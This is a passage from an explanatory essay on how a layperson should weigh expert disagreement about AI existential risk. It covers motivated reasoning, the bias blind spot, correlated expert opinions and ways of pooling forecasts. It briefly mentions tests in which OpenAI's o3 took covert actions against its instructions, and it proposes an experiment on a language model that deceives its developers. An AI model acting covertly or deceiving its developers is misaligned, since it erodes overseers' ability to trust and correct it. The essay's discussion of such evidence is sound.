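When he asks Lund the questions, she admits that she would probably have to resign if she came to believe the risk was 20%. Then she finds a blog post from her student days, when she owned no shares, in which she put the risk at 2%. Her job may explain why her estimate fell from 2% to 1%, but not why she was a sceptic in the first place. She also remembers two classmates who thought the risk was far higher and turned down jobs at her company. One of them now works at a safety institute, where nearly everyone agrees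 with him.

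## Checking for emotional causes and differences in method

Maria Lund's old blog post shows that she doubted the risk arguments before her salary or career could have influenced her. Peter Hale still doesn't know why she doubted them. Perhaps she couldn't bear to think about human extinction and was glad to find a flaw. Or perhaps she distrusts long theoretical arguments, whatever their conclusion. Fear would be a reason to discount her opinion, but Hale should perhaps share her distrust of long theoretical arguments.

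### Why an expert might want the arguments to be wrong

Nobody enjoys thinking that AI might kill their children, and an expert can stop thinking about it by deciding that the argument is weak. Someone who has spent thirty years on AI research also has to face the possibility that the work was harmful. Dislike of people in AI safety may play a part too. Yann LeCun thinks they usually have an agenda, and a researcher who agrees may have little patience with what they say. But experts may have come to dislike them after rejecting the argument, since people often lose respect for someone who keeps repeating an argument they find foolish.

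Yoshua Bengio described his own reluctance in August 2023, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. In 2019 he had read a draft of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, which warns about losing control of superhuman AI. He says he understood Russell's argument but didn't take in what it meant for him and his career. He went on with his research and felt good about it, "somehow looking the other way". He explains that people want to believe their work serves a good purpose, so they find comfort in reassuring arguments. TIME's *Yoshua Bengio* quotes him comparing the change of mind to learning that you have been building a bomb.

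This is better evidence than an opponent's guess about Bengio's motives, but he also gives ordinary reasons for his earlier view. He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to seem threatening. When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures and found some. Within two months it had impressed him, and by August 2023 he was 90% confident that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years. He read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

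Bengio had as much invested in his career in 2023 as in 2019, so his attachment to it can't explain why he changed his mind when he did. The new evidence about timing is a better explanation. Attachment may explain why an argument he already understood had so little effect on him for almost four years. Even this depends on his memory, and people who have changed sides may remember their old view as less reasonable than it was.

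### Motivated reasoning and its limit

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) reviews the psychological research on how people's wishes affect their conclusions. Kunda argues that when people want a particular answer, rather than simply the right one, this influences which memories and rules of inference they use. A student who wants to believe that she will do well may recall more of her successes than her failures. She doesn't notice that her recall was one-sided, so the conclusion feels objective to her.

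According to Kunda, however, people who want to reach a conclusion still try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and if they can't, they often accept the unwelcome answer. In an experiment she ran with B. R. Sherman, people read one of two versions of a study, which found that caffeine either sped up or slowed down the progress of a serious disease. Heavy caffeine users who read that it sped up the disease, and light users who read that it slowed the disease down, had a reason to dislike the result, and they rated the study's methods as less sound than other readers did. But they still recognised that some parts of the study were stronger than others.

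Expertise doesn't seem to prevent motivated reasoning. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, the legal scholar Dan Kahan says that even expert scientists sometimes judge evidence by whether they like its conclusion, in deliberate analysis as well as in gut reactions. Kunda describes a study of arguments about raising the drinking age to 21. People who cared more about the issue thought about the arguments more thoroughly, but a larger share of their thoughts about the opposing side were unfavourable. They also already held more extreme opinions, which may account for some of this. An expert can therefore pass Hale's test of engagement and still be biased.

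People reason more carefully when they expect to justify their judgements to others. In several experiments that Kunda reviews, they relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes, although in Philip Tetlock's studies this worked only if they knew before seeing the evidence that they would have to justify themselves. The participants in the 2023 debate on AI risk knew from the start that they would have to defend their forecasts, which is a reason to trust their reasoning more than an answer someone gives a journalist on the spot. It is only a small reason, because most people in the experiments didn't care which answer was right, whereas the debaters had already taken a side.

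Kunda's limit means that Hale can still treat a motivated expert's rejection as some evidence against an argument. If Lund needs a respectable objection before she can reject an argument, she will find it harder to reject a sound argument than an unsound one. How much harder depends on the subject. A mathematician who hopes that a proof is wrong still has to find a faulty line, but someone who hopes that Carlsmith is wrong can choose from dozens of respectable objections, many of which Hale has already heard. A concerned expert who hopes that Carlsmith is right can find a respectable reply to each objection just as easily.

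### Why an expert might want the arguments to be right

People can gain from holding a belief, such as their friends' approval, even when its truth would be terrible for them. Joshi, in *Debunking Creedal Beliefs*, discusses political beliefs that do the individual almost no harm if they are wrong but that other people watch closely. Estimates of extinction risk are similar. If a researcher at a safety institute says 30% when the right figure is 3%, she will probably never suffer for the mistake, but her colleagues will soon notice if she changes her answer to 3%. Someone who says 30% in a machine learning department where colleagues laugh at the subject faces social pressure to give a lower number. Joshi adds that political knowledge seems to make people's reasoning more biased, so Hale shouldn't assume that the best-informed members of either group are the least affected by this pressure.

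Public statements also make it harder to change one's mind. Bengio has signed an open letter and testified to the US Senate, and if he came to think the risk was negligible, he would have to say that he had frightened people for nothing. To change his mind, LeCun would have to admit that he had mocked a real danger for more than a decade. Bengio is now one of the best-known advocates on his side, but he recognizes the problem and advises researchers not to present themselves as staunch advocates of a single view.

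Believing the risk arguments can also make a person's life feel important, apart from her standing among colleagues. Someone who would otherwise be writing software for an insurance company might find it hard to give up the belief that she is helping to save humanity. But the people building AI can get the same feeling, because they can believe they are about to cure disease and end poverty.

Some people who worry about AI risk discuss such motives openly. In *Psychology of AI doomers and AI optimists*, Joep Meindertsma and Igor Ivanov consider psychological reasons both for worrying about AI and for dismissing the risk. Meindertsma founded the campaign group PauseAI, and Ivanov is a psychotherapist who helps people working on AI safety.

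Concerned experts can reply that they would be delighted to be wrong. Bengio writes in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry". Many of his allies are enthusiastic about technology and hope that AI will one day cure their relatives, so they have a motive to accept any good argument that it is safe. That is a fair point, but a person can want good news about the world and also want to keep her friends, and she may not know which wish influences her more.

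### Different standards of evidence

Some experts reject the risk arguments because of how they judge evidence on every subject. In early 2022 Jacob Steinhardt described two approaches to machine learning safety, which he called Engineering and Philosophy. People who take the engineering approach start from existing systems and look for problems that are already serious, or that are minor now but likely to get worse. People who take the philosophical approach start from very advanced systems that nobody has built and use thought experiments such as Nick Bostrom's AI that turns everything into paperclips.

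Both groups think that AI systems with the wrong objectives are an important problem. The engineers point to cases such as Facebook's recommendation software, while the philosophers rely on abstract arguments. Those arguments also make the philosophers more confident that the problem is large and could threaten humanity's existence. The groups disagree strongly on other questions. If a self-driving car fails in conditions it has never encountered, a philosopher may expect more data to fix the fault, and worry more about tasks for which humans could never supply the right data. In Steinhardt's experience, committed engineers find the philosophers confused, and committed philosophers think that most engineering work has little to do with long-term safety.

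Steinhardt at first sided more with the engineers, but came to think that most machine learning researchers underrate the philosophers. He argues by the engineers' own standard, which is evidence from past systems. Larger AI systems have repeatedly shown abilities and faults that smaller ones lacked, so anyone who extrapolates from past systems should expect more surprises. Experiments on today's systems may miss a failure that appears only in later ones, and a thought experiment may be the only way to anticipate it. But he finds neither approach satisfactory alone, and thinks the philosophers underrate data, because well-chosen experiments on current systems have taught researchers a surprising amount about later ones.

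Researchers who take the engineering approach can still expect powerful AI soon. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) predicts that AI will reach human-level technical ability within two to four years but affect the economy much more slowly. If those systems are mostly larger versions of current ones, researchers can test safety methods now, and a method that shows no sign of working on current models probably won't work later. A researcher with this outlook could dismiss much of the theoretical literature and still work full-time on AI safety.

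Other experts expect the world to change slowly. Most years resemble the year before, and forecasters who remember this avoid many bad predictions. Such differences in worldview were among the better explanations of the gap that remained after the 2023 debate. They aren't faults, but they can lead to mistakes when something new happens.

Machine learning researchers can reasonably demand experimental evidence in their field because, as Bengio points out, they can easily run many controlled experiments before drawing a conclusion. They can't run such experiments on the loss of human control, because nobody has any record of dealing with machines more intelligent than people. So they have to reason more like social scientists, which many of them have never had to do.

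The word "conservative" causes further confusion. Bengio repeats a story about the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard, who discussed in 1939 whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Fermi put the chance at 10% and thought the conservative thing was to play it down. Szilard thought it was to assume a chain reaction would happen and take precautions. Fermi was being careful about what a scientist should claim, while Szilard was thinking about what a society should prepare for. An AI researcher who tells Hale there is "no evidence" of existential risk may be speaking as Fermi did, and may privately put the risk at 10%. Asking her for a number would help Hale judge whether she is a sceptic.

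### Refusing an argument that one cannot refute

In one essay, Scott Alexander defends people who hear an argument, can't find anything wrong with it and still don't believe it. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history and claimed that Venus had once been a comet. Velikovsky convinced him. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed just as conclusive, and the replies to the rebuttals, which did too. Reading other cranks finally helped, because each had an overwhelming case for a different theory. They couldn't all be right, so he concluded that he couldn't judge arguments about ancient history and decided to believe the professors.

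Alexander calls this attitude *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* and defends it using the likelihood ratio. If false arguments on some subject sound as convincing to you as true ones, then finding an argument convincing is no evidence for its conclusion, and you should keep the opinion you had before. Alexander thinks most people should do this most of the time, because otherwise any clever salesman or extremist could talk them into anything. He still trusts his own reasoning on most subjects, except when he faces notoriously deceptive kinds of argument in fields he knows little about.

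Hale knows little about machine learning, so Carlsmith's argument might have sounded just as good to him if it were wrong. Lund has spent years finding out which plausible ideas about the effects of training on AI systems fail, so she should be able to tell good arguments on that subject from bad ones. If she says that she can't fault the second premise but doesn't believe it, she is not using expertise that Hale lacks. But she is as much an outsider as he is on how governments behave in an emergency.

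Alexander's solution also works less well for AI than for ancient history. He could rely on a consensus of archaeologists, but the leading AI researchers disagree with one another. Sticking with your earlier opinion doesn't help if you had none, and it lets sceptics and worried people both keep their original views. Alexander also admits that if everyone refused to follow surprising arguments, nobody would discover that a basic belief was wrong, so a society needs some people who do follow them.

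### Evidence about this argument or about its kind

Suppose Lund tells Hale that she rejects Carlsmith's argument because bold conclusions that rest on several untested steps are usually wrong. She would have said this whether or not his premises were true, so Hale learns nothing about them from her rejection. Her reason may still be worth hearing, because he could have overlooked how often arguments of this kind have failed.

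Hale can use that fact himself. Suppose one in twenty such arguments turns out to be sound. Before he considers the details of this one, he should give it odds of 1 to 19. If the details then impress him, and a sound argument is four times as likely to impress him as an unsound one, the odds become 4 to 19, a probability of about 17%. He has now taken the poor record into account, so other sceptics who appeal to it give him no reason to go lower, however many there are.

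The one-in-twenty figure is invented, and a real one would depend on which arguments Hale counted. The record is terrible if he counts every prophecy of the end of the world, but it looks better if he counts only scientists' warnings about technologies in their own field. One of those scientists was Szilard, who was right about the chain reaction. Fermi himself ran the first controlled one in 1942. Sceptics tend to prefer the broader list and concerned experts the narrower one. Neither is obviously right, so Hale should be suspicious of any precise figure.

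An expert who applies the same caution to each premise is more useful to Hale. She might say that she distrusts theories about what goals AI systems will develop, but that she looked at the experiments and found the bad behaviour rare and easy to train away. That claim is specific to this argument and could turn out to be false. Hale can also check whether she means it. Steinhardt's engineers ask for evidence from real systems, and researchers have produced more of it since 2022, including the tests in which OpenAI's o3 took covert actions against its instructions. A sceptic who objected to the lack of such evidence should have become at least slightly less sceptical. If she now dismisses each new experiment as artificial without saying what a good one would look like, the lack of evidence was probably not her real reason for rejecting the argument.

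### The limits of explaining people by their biases

The arguments for AI existential risk may be unsound even if someone rejects them because they frighten her. Inferring that they are sound from her fear would be the genetic fallacy, judging a claim true or false by how a person came to believe it. A man who believes that 17 is a prime number because he dreamt it is still right, but his opinion is no evidence that 17 is prime. Anyone who learns of the dream must find out about 17 some other way.

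People are also bad at judging who is biased. Psychologists call one form of this the bias blind spot. In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Pronin, Lin and Ross gave 24 Stanford students descriptions of eight common biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances. The researchers called each bias a "tendency" or an "effect" to avoid putting the students on their guard. The students rated how strongly they showed each tendency, and how strongly the average American did, on a scale from 1 to 9. They gave themselves an average of 5.31 and the average American 6.75.

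Stanford students might be less biased than the average American, so Pronin and colleagues asked 30 students in the following year's class to compare themselves with their classmates. They still rated themselves as less biased, at 5.05 against 5.85 for their classmates, which can't be accurate for a whole class. But they didn't rate themselves better than their classmates on procrastination, fear of public speaking or underestimating how long a task will take. People eventually notice those failings, but a biased judgement feels just like a fair one. A survey of 76 travellers at San Francisco airport gave similar results.

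In a follow-up study, people who had rated themselves better than average read an explanation of how a bias towards overrating oneself could have affected them, and still insisted that their ratings were accurate. In another, people took a test of social intelligence, learned whether they had passed, and then judged how valid the test was. They saw self-serving bias in a fellow participant's judgement but not in their own, although their own was just as self-serving. These were small studies of everyday biases, and none of the participants was estimating an existential risk. But according to *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (2022), other researchers have often found the same pattern, even in children.

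Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, considers when we can discount an opponent as biased. Like Christensen, he rejects inferring an opponent's bias from our own conviction that we are right. A slightly better argument is that the evidence is so overwhelming that only a biased person could resist it. That may be fair to members of the Flat Earth Society who have seen photographs of Earth from space, but nobody has such direct evidence about the year 2100.

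A more promising method is to point to something that usually distorts people's judgement. If the man beside you at a school music contest prefers Aksel's playing and turns out to be Aksel's father, you can reasonably ignore his opinion. But Ballantyne adds that if the father is also a professional contest judge, trained to resist favouring his own students, you no longer know whether he is biased. Lund may be in a similar position. She is proud of her models, but her work also discourages wishful thinking, because if she only hopes a model will work, it soon fails in front of her colleagues. Hale can't tell whether that discipline carries over to Lund's views on extinction.

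People also discount opponents whom they judge to be more biased than themselves. Ballantyne quotes the philosopher Richard Fumerton, who thinks he has more self-knowledge than a great many other academics, and therefore a more neutral view of philosophy and politics. He may be right, but the bias blind spot would make most people think the same about themselves. Disagreement alone can also make people see someone as biased. In one experiment that Ballantyne cites, students who opposed the invasion of Iraq thought the US president was more biased by self-interest than supporters did.

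Ballantyne compares looking into your own mind for bias to a pilot redoing her fuel calculations above 10,000 feet. The pilot knows that lack of oxygen can ruin her judgement without her noticing, so her calculations would seem correct to her whether or not they were. She needs an oxygen detector or some other check that the altitude doesn't affect. Ballantyne concludes that we can reasonably discount those who disagree with us much less often than we would like, and that we may therefore have to become less confident.

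Thomas Kelly, who defended the total evidence view, replies in *Bias Defended* that an unbiased person is generally in a stronger position to resist disagreement than a biased one. That may be true, but it helps Hale no more than Kelly's earlier view did, because Hale would need to know whether he himself is biased.

Ballantyne's argument does not rule out every accusation of bias. The tobacco studies, for example, compared authors with industry links with authors without them, so the result didn't depend on anyone's feeling of being neutral. His argument counts most against the casual accusations common in the AI dispute, in which one camp says the other can't face the truth, and the other replies that the first enjoys the drama.

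### Whether an explanation predicts who rejects the arguments

Explanations based on emotion or method, like those based on financial interest, should count only if they predict who will reject the argument.

One of Kunda's own experiments shows how to test this. She gave men and women an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Men who consumed a lot were no more doubtful than other men, and women's caffeine use made no difference when the article described the health risks as minor. Heavy users were therefore more doubtful only when they had something serious to lose, as motivated reasoning predicts. If the women had doubted the article because they already believed caffeine was harmless, men who consumed a lot should have been more doubtful too, since they presumably believed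 the same.

Attachment to one's life's work is a poor explanation of why some experts are sceptics and others are not. Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and LeCun had invested about equally in neural networks, but only LeCun rejects the arguments. Most superforecasters have no life's work in AI to protect, yet in the 2022 tournament they were more sceptical than the AI specialists. Attachment may still have influenced particular people, as Bengio says it influenced him.

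Dread is harder to test for. The superforecasters also gave lower estimates than the specialists for nuclear and biological disasters, which could mean that they were avoiding frightening thoughts or that they expect change to be slow. Hale can separate the two explanations by asking about good outcomes, such as whether AI will cure most cancers within ten years. A person who distrusts dramatic forecasts should doubt this too, but avoiding dread gives no reason to doubt it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy slowly and doubt that it will take over, so a difference in method fits them well. It doesn't fit LeCun, who thinks human-level AI could arrive within five to ten years. His confidence must come from something else, such as his belief that engineers can design safe objectives, and Hale has to judge that belief directly.

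Group loyalty might explain some of the concern among experts, but it is probably not the main cause. If it were, researchers outside the safety community would hardly be worried. Yet in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers who had barely thought about the subject were as worried as the rest, and probably few of them had friends at safety institutes whose approval they wanted. Loyalty might help explain why estimates of the risk are often several times higher inside the safety community, but they might also be higher because worried people join it.

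A better test would copy Kunda's method more closely. Someone could write two versions of a report on an experiment with a language model, identical except that one finds the model deceiving its developers and the other finds it honest. Sceptics and concerned experts would each receive one version at random and rate the experiment's methods. If sceptics gave the methods lower marks when the model was deceptive, and concerned experts gave them lower marks when it was honest, both groups would be judging evidence partly by its conclusion. This test would measure that fault in the same way in both groups, but it wouldn't show whether wishes or earlier beliefs caused it.

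Hale can at least ask Lund the question about good news. She gives AI a 3% chance of curing most cancers within ten years, and says her company's investors wouldn't like that answer. Someone who was only looking for comfort, or protecting her shares, would probably have given a higher number. Her 1% for existential risk seems to come more from a general distrust of dramatic forecasts. Hale therefore has less reason to suspect her of wishful thinking, but he has to be careful not to count that distrust again as new evidence when the next sceptic expresses it.

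## Calculating how far to lower confidence

Peter Hale has checked whether Maria Lund knows the risk arguments, who pays her, and why she might want the arguments to be wrong. He can now work out how much her rejection should lower his confidence in them. The numbers below are invented for illustration, because nobody has measured how often experts reject sound and unsound arguments about the distant future.

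Hale is testing the claim that the risk arguments are sound, meaning that they establish a substantial risk. He starts with a credence of 60%, or odds of 3 to 2. This fits his 20% estimate of the risk itself if he would put the risk at 30% given sound arguments and 5% given unsound ones, since 60% of 30% plus 40% of 5% is 20%. The 5% is above zero because bad arguments can have true conclusions.

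### One rejection

Hale counts an expert as rejecting the arguments if she puts the risk at 1% or less, and as accepting them if she puts it higher. Suppose an engaged, unbiased expert would reject sound arguments 20% of the time, because able people sometimes fail to recognize good arguments, and unsound arguments only 60% of the time, because they are sometimes persuaded by bad ones.

Her rejection is then three times as likely if the arguments are unsound as if they are sound, so the likelihood ratio is 3 against the claim. Hale divides his odds of 3 to 2 by three and gets 1 to 2, a credence of 33%. His estimate of the risk falls from 20% to about 13%.

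If she accepts the arguments, he compares how often she accepts sound arguments (80%) with how often she accepts unsound ones (40%). The ratio is 2, so his odds that the arguments are sound double to 3 to 1, or 75%.

### Experts who would reject the arguments either way

Some experts would reject the arguments whether or not they were sound, because of their careers, their fears or the opinions of their colleagues. The truth-insensitive share, b, is the fraction of the group made up of these experts. Hale can't tell which members they are.

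Take 100 experts with b at 0.5. Fifty reject the arguments automatically. Of the other 50, ten reject them if they are sound and 30 if they are unsound. That makes 60 rejections in the first case and 80 in the second, so a rejection by a random member has a ratio of 80 to 60, or 1.33. For any b, the ratio against the claim is:

(b + 0.6(1 − b)) / (b + 0.2(1 − b))

| Truth-insensitive share (b) | Ratio against the claim | Credence after one rejection | Credence after one acceptance |
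|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 33% | 75% |
| 0.25 | 1.75 | 46% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 53% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 1.04 | 59% | 75% |
| 1 | 1 | 60% | nobody accepts |

If only a quarter of the group is truth-insensitive, a rejection lowers Hale's credence by about half as much as it would with no bias. But the ratio reaches 1 only when b does, so a rejection remains some evidence against the arguments as long as one member of the group would have responded to their quality, though at b = 0.9 it lowers Hale's credence by only one percentage point.

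The last column doesn't change, because the truth-insensitive members never accept the arguments. With b at 0.5, 40 of the 100 experts accept the arguments if they are sound and 20 if they are unsound, so the ratio is still 2. If an engineer at a company full of sceptics tells Hale that the arguments convinced her, he can therefore give her opinion the same weight as an unbiased expert's.

The same thing happens in reverse at a safety institute where half the staff would accept the arguments whatever their quality. Ninety out of 100 accept them if they are sound and 70 if they are unsound, so one acceptance has a ratio of only 1.29 and takes Hale from 60% to 66%. A doubter at the institute keeps the full ratio of 3 and takes him down to 33%. (Both results assume that biased members never break ranks. If a few people disagree with their colleagues for the attention, dissent is worth less.)

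Hale can't work out b from the proportion of sceptics. Suppose 80% of a department rejects the arguments. He would expect this if the arguments were unsound and b were 0.5, but also if they were sound and b were 0.75. He needs other evidence, such as a comparison between people who have an interest in the answer and people who don't.

### Opinions that depend on one another

Suppose that ten members of the group with b at 0.5 all reject the arguments. If Hale treats them as independent, he divides his odds by 1.33 ten times, or by about 18, and his credence drops to 8%. That would be right only if the experts made their mistakes independently. But experts tend to share training, data and methods, and they read one another's work. Broomell and Budescu (2009) modeled such overlap mathematically in *Why Are Experts Correlated?* and found that the correlation between the pieces of information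 experts use was especially important. When all the information supports the same conclusion, experts will agree even if they weigh it differently.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth the same as a smaller number of independent ones. If N experts are equally accurate and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the equivalent number is:

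N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Ten experts with a correlation of 0.5 therefore count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent experts. Hale should raise 1.33 to the power of 1.8, which gives a combined ratio of about 1.7. His credence then falls to 47%, instead of the 8% he would reach if the ten experts were independent, and his estimate of the risk falls from 20% to about 17%.

Kahn (2012), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, derives the same formula for experts whose log-odds follow a normal distribution, and points out that its result cannot exceed 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.5, any number of experts therefore counts for at most two independent ones. If a thousand more members of the group told Hale that they rejected the arguments, his credence would fall only from 47% to 46%.

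Real experts often agree more closely than this. Broomell and Budescu describe a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* forecast how many pages the magazine would sell each year, and the average correlation between their forecasts was 0.60. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. At 0.78, ten experts would count as about 1.2 independent ones. But these figures probably exaggerate the problem, because experts also agree when they are right, and the formula concerns only the errors they share. Nobody has measured the correlation between experts' errors about human extinction, so 0.5 is a guess.

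Hale can reduce the dependence among his experts when he chooses whom to interview. Broomell and Budescu cite Hogarth's finding that adding an expert who differs from the rest can be more useful than adding the one with the best individual record. After interviewing five machine learning researchers from similar departments, Hale would probably learn more from a political scientist who has studied the arguments than from a sixth such researcher.

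Dependence also makes unanimous mistakes much more common. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates panels of AI systems, but the arithmetic would be the same for people. If 14 independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, all 14 will be wrong about once in 20 million questions. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, all 14 will be wrong about once in 66 questions.

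The formula is exact for normally distributed signals, and Clemen and Winkler think the normal case should often be a reasonable approximation. For yes-or-no verdicts like Lund's, the formula is only a guide. Clemen (1987) studied both kinds of case in *Combining Overlapping Information* and reported that dependence has some surprising effects.

With Hale's numbers, ten rejections can be weaker evidence than one. Suppose he thinks it equally likely that everyone in a certain department judges the arguments independently and without bias, and that everyone there would reject them whether or not they were sound. One rejection has a ratio of 1.33, as before. If he asks ten members and all ten reject the arguments, the ratio for the ten rejections together is only 1.006. Ten unbiased experts would all reject unsound arguments only 0.6% of the time, so Hale should conclude that these ten would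 almost certainly have rejected the arguments either way.

If two of the department's ten members had accepted the arguments, their dissent would show that the members think for themselves. The other eight rejections would then each count at the full ratio of 3, and together would be overwhelming evidence against the arguments. A department's scepticism is therefore stronger evidence when a few members disagree than when it is unanimous.

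### Counting both sides

Hale goes back to unbiased, independent experts and asks ten of them. Seven accept the arguments and three reject them. Each acceptance doubles his odds, so the seven together multiply them by 128. Each rejection divides his odds by 3, so the three together divide them by 27. The net effect is to multiply his odds by 128/27, or about 4.7, which raises his credence from 60% to 88%. If all ten had accepted the arguments, his odds would have been multiplied by 1,024 and his credence would have risen to 99.9%.

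The three rejections left Hale less confident than he would have been if all ten experts had agreed. But the ten opinions together still support the claim, because three rejections is closer to the two he would expect if the arguments are sound than to the six he would expect if they are not. A concerned expert can therefore be right that expert opinion supports the arguments, while a sceptic is right that the rejections count against them. With a fourth rejection, the ratio would be 64/81 and Hale's confidence would end at 54%, slightly below where it started.

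Correlation shrinks all of these effects. At a correlation of 0.5, the seven acceptances and three rejections have a combined ratio of only 1.3, which puts Hale's confidence at 67%. Ten acceptances would put it at 84%.

The truth-insensitive share, b, can make an even larger difference. Suppose that of ten independent experts, seven reject the arguments and three accept them. If none of them is biased, the likelihood ratio is about 273 to 1 against the claim, and Hale's credence falls to 0.5%. If they come from the sceptical group, with b at 0.5, the ratio is 1.07 to 1 in favour, and his credence rises to 62%. In that group he would expect six rejections if the arguments are sound and eight if they are not, so seven rejections are almost no evidence either way.

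A concerned expert could therefore dismiss nearly any number of sceptics by claiming that most of them are biased, and a sceptic could do the same to a safety institute. Hale should write down his value for b, with his reasons, before he counts the opinions. If he has no good evidence about b, he should try several values and report how much the answer changes.

### Combining two forecasts

When experts give probabilities, Hale can combine the numbers directly instead of reducing them to yes or no, but the answer depends heavily on the rule he uses. The two groups in the 2023 debate ended with medians of 20% and 0.12%. The last column of the table shows the results if the sceptics had said one in a million instead.

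| Rule | 20% and 0.12% | 20% and one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the probabilities | 10% | 10% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 1.7% | 0.05% |
| Product of the odds | 0.03% | 0.000025% |

Hale converts both probabilities to odds and multiplies them to get the product. The geometric mean is the square root of that product.

Dietrich and List (2014) argue in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that averaging probabilities can be justified as a fair procedure, since it lets a group represent everybody's opinion, but not as a way to reflect the evidence. To reflect the evidence, they favour the geometric rule when people's opinions rest on shared information, and multiplication when each person has private information.

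Multiplying two people's opinions can combine evidence they gathered separately. *Updating on the evidence of others* (Pettigrew and Weisberg, 2024) describes two friends who know nothing about a coin's bias and each toss it 20 times in private. One gets five heads and the other gets 15. If they average their opinions about the bias, they will conclude that a bias towards heads and a bias towards tails are each more likely than a fair coin. But together they have seen 20 heads in 40 tosses, which suggests that the coin is roughly fair. Multiplying their opinions gives exactly the answer they would have reached from seeing all 40 tosses.

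Multiplication can also produce a result more extreme than anyone's opinion. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) call this synergy and think it desirable. In Kahn's example, the starting odds are even, one expert says 70% and another says 80%. If the two experts are independent, the combined probability is 88%, because each has found separate evidence for the same conclusion. If they are nearly copies of each other, the combined probability stays between their estimates.

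In the AI case, multiplication gives an implausible 0.03%, lower than even the sceptics expect. This happens because the rule treats 50% as the neutral starting point, so it counts the concerned group's 20% as evidence against a catastrophe. Pettigrew and Weisberg correct for this by dividing by the other person's starting odds. The combined figure would then be 2.9% if both groups had started at 1%, or 0.6% if both had started at 5%. But nobody knows where the debaters started, and they had already shared most of their evidence during eight weeks of discussion. Pettigrew and Weisberg also warn that multiplication fails for an opinion about a single event, such as the next toss, and human extinction is a single event.

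That leaves the plain average and the geometric mean. The geometric mean has usually been more accurate on questions that have since been settled, but none of those questions was about human extinction. It also depends heavily on the smallest number. As the table shows, the combined risk falls by a factor of more than 30 if the sceptics write one in a million instead of 0.12%. People are bad at expressing tiny probabilities, so Hale has the least reason to trust the figure that would affect his result most.

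The plain average hardly moves in response to that change, which is a fault if the sceptics know something that justifies the smaller number. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends averaging, using the example of someone who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and doesn't know which to trust. Averaging makes sense if one expert is about right and the other is badly wrong. That description fits the AI dispute fairly well, because the two camps seem to have different pictures of the world rather than just making small errors around the same answer.

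If Hale thinks the two camps are equally likely to be right, 10% is the correct figure for him. But the even split between the camps only reflects how the organisers recruited participants. If Hale trusted the sceptics nine times as much as the other camp, his average would be 2.1%.

### Common errors

Three mistakes are especially easy to make in such calculations.

1. Counting reasons twice. The ratio of 3 assumes that Hale hears only an expert's verdict. If he had already lowered his credence to 60% because of Lund's objection, her verdict might deserve a ratio of only 1.2, and his credence would fall to 56% and not to 33%.

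2. Counting only one side. If Hale goes looking for ten informed sceptics in a field of many thousands, he will find them whether the arguments are sound or not. The ratio for his discovery is then close to 1, however impressive the ten people are. The ratios above apply only to experts he chose without knowing their opinions. A campaigner who collects quotations from ten worried scientists has learned equally little.

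3. Mixing different kinds of rejection. Suppose ten researchers say they reject the case for AI risk. Four mean that the technology is far away, three would rather spend the money on pandemics, and one puts the risk at 3%. Only two think that the arguments fail to establish a substantial risk. If Hale counts all ten as independent rejections from the group with b at 0.5, his credence falls to 8%. If he counts the two, it falls to 46%. He should ask the other eight for a probability, since some of them may accept the arguments.

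### Whether the new number changes what to do

After hearing ten sceptics whose opinions are correlated, Hale has lowered his estimate of the risk from 20% to 17%. This change makes no difference to many decisions, and some philosophers think even a much larger fall would make none.

In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, Richard Chappell makes what he calls an ultra-minimal argument. Humanity will develop superintelligent AI sooner or later, and a reasonable person should give at least a 1% chance that it arrives within five years. The stakes are so high that nobody can be confident humanity would survive it for long, and even slow progress could gradually disempower people. We shouldn't neglect credible near-term risks of that kind, so AI risk calls for urgent research and precautions. Chappell asks anyone who disagrees to say which premise they reject.

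The 1% in Chappell's argument is the chance that the technology arrives, not the chance of a catastrophe. If a catastrophe would follow in one case in ten, the risk is 0.1%, close to the sceptics' median in the 2023 debate. He would still want precautions. In an earlier essay, *X-Risk Agnosticism*, he says he would want safety engineers at a nearby nuclear plant even though he puts its chance of catastrophic failure in his lifetime below 0.1%.

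The essay covers all existential risks together, and Chappell leans towards a probability of about 1% for this century. He reaches this by spreading his credence over several ways of estimating the risk, including the reassuring record of human survival and the opinions of worried AI experts. A good objection might persuade him to lower his estimate from 1% to 0.1%, but he can't imagine one that would refute all the more pessimistic approaches at once. He thinks society could ignore the danger only if it could be extremely confident that it won't happen, perhaps putting the probability below one in a million. He also rejects spending 99.9% of the world's resources on it.

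The main objection is that this kind of reasoning would support too many other claims. A commenter on Chappell's post observed that many intelligent people believe in alien visitors or extrasensory perception and have spent years studying them. Hinduism has 1.2 billion followers, including far more professors than believe human-level AI is near, and its stakes are also enormous. By the same reasoning, an outsider should give Hinduism at least a 1% chance of being true and act accordingly.

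Philosophers call the extreme version Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands your wallet and threatens some vast harm if you refuse. If you doubt him, he can always threaten a larger harm, until even a tiny probability seems to justify handing it over. Chappell is inclined to answer that a claim of harm becomes less probable in proportion to the size of the harm. He finds the stakes of existential risk much more credible than the mugger's.

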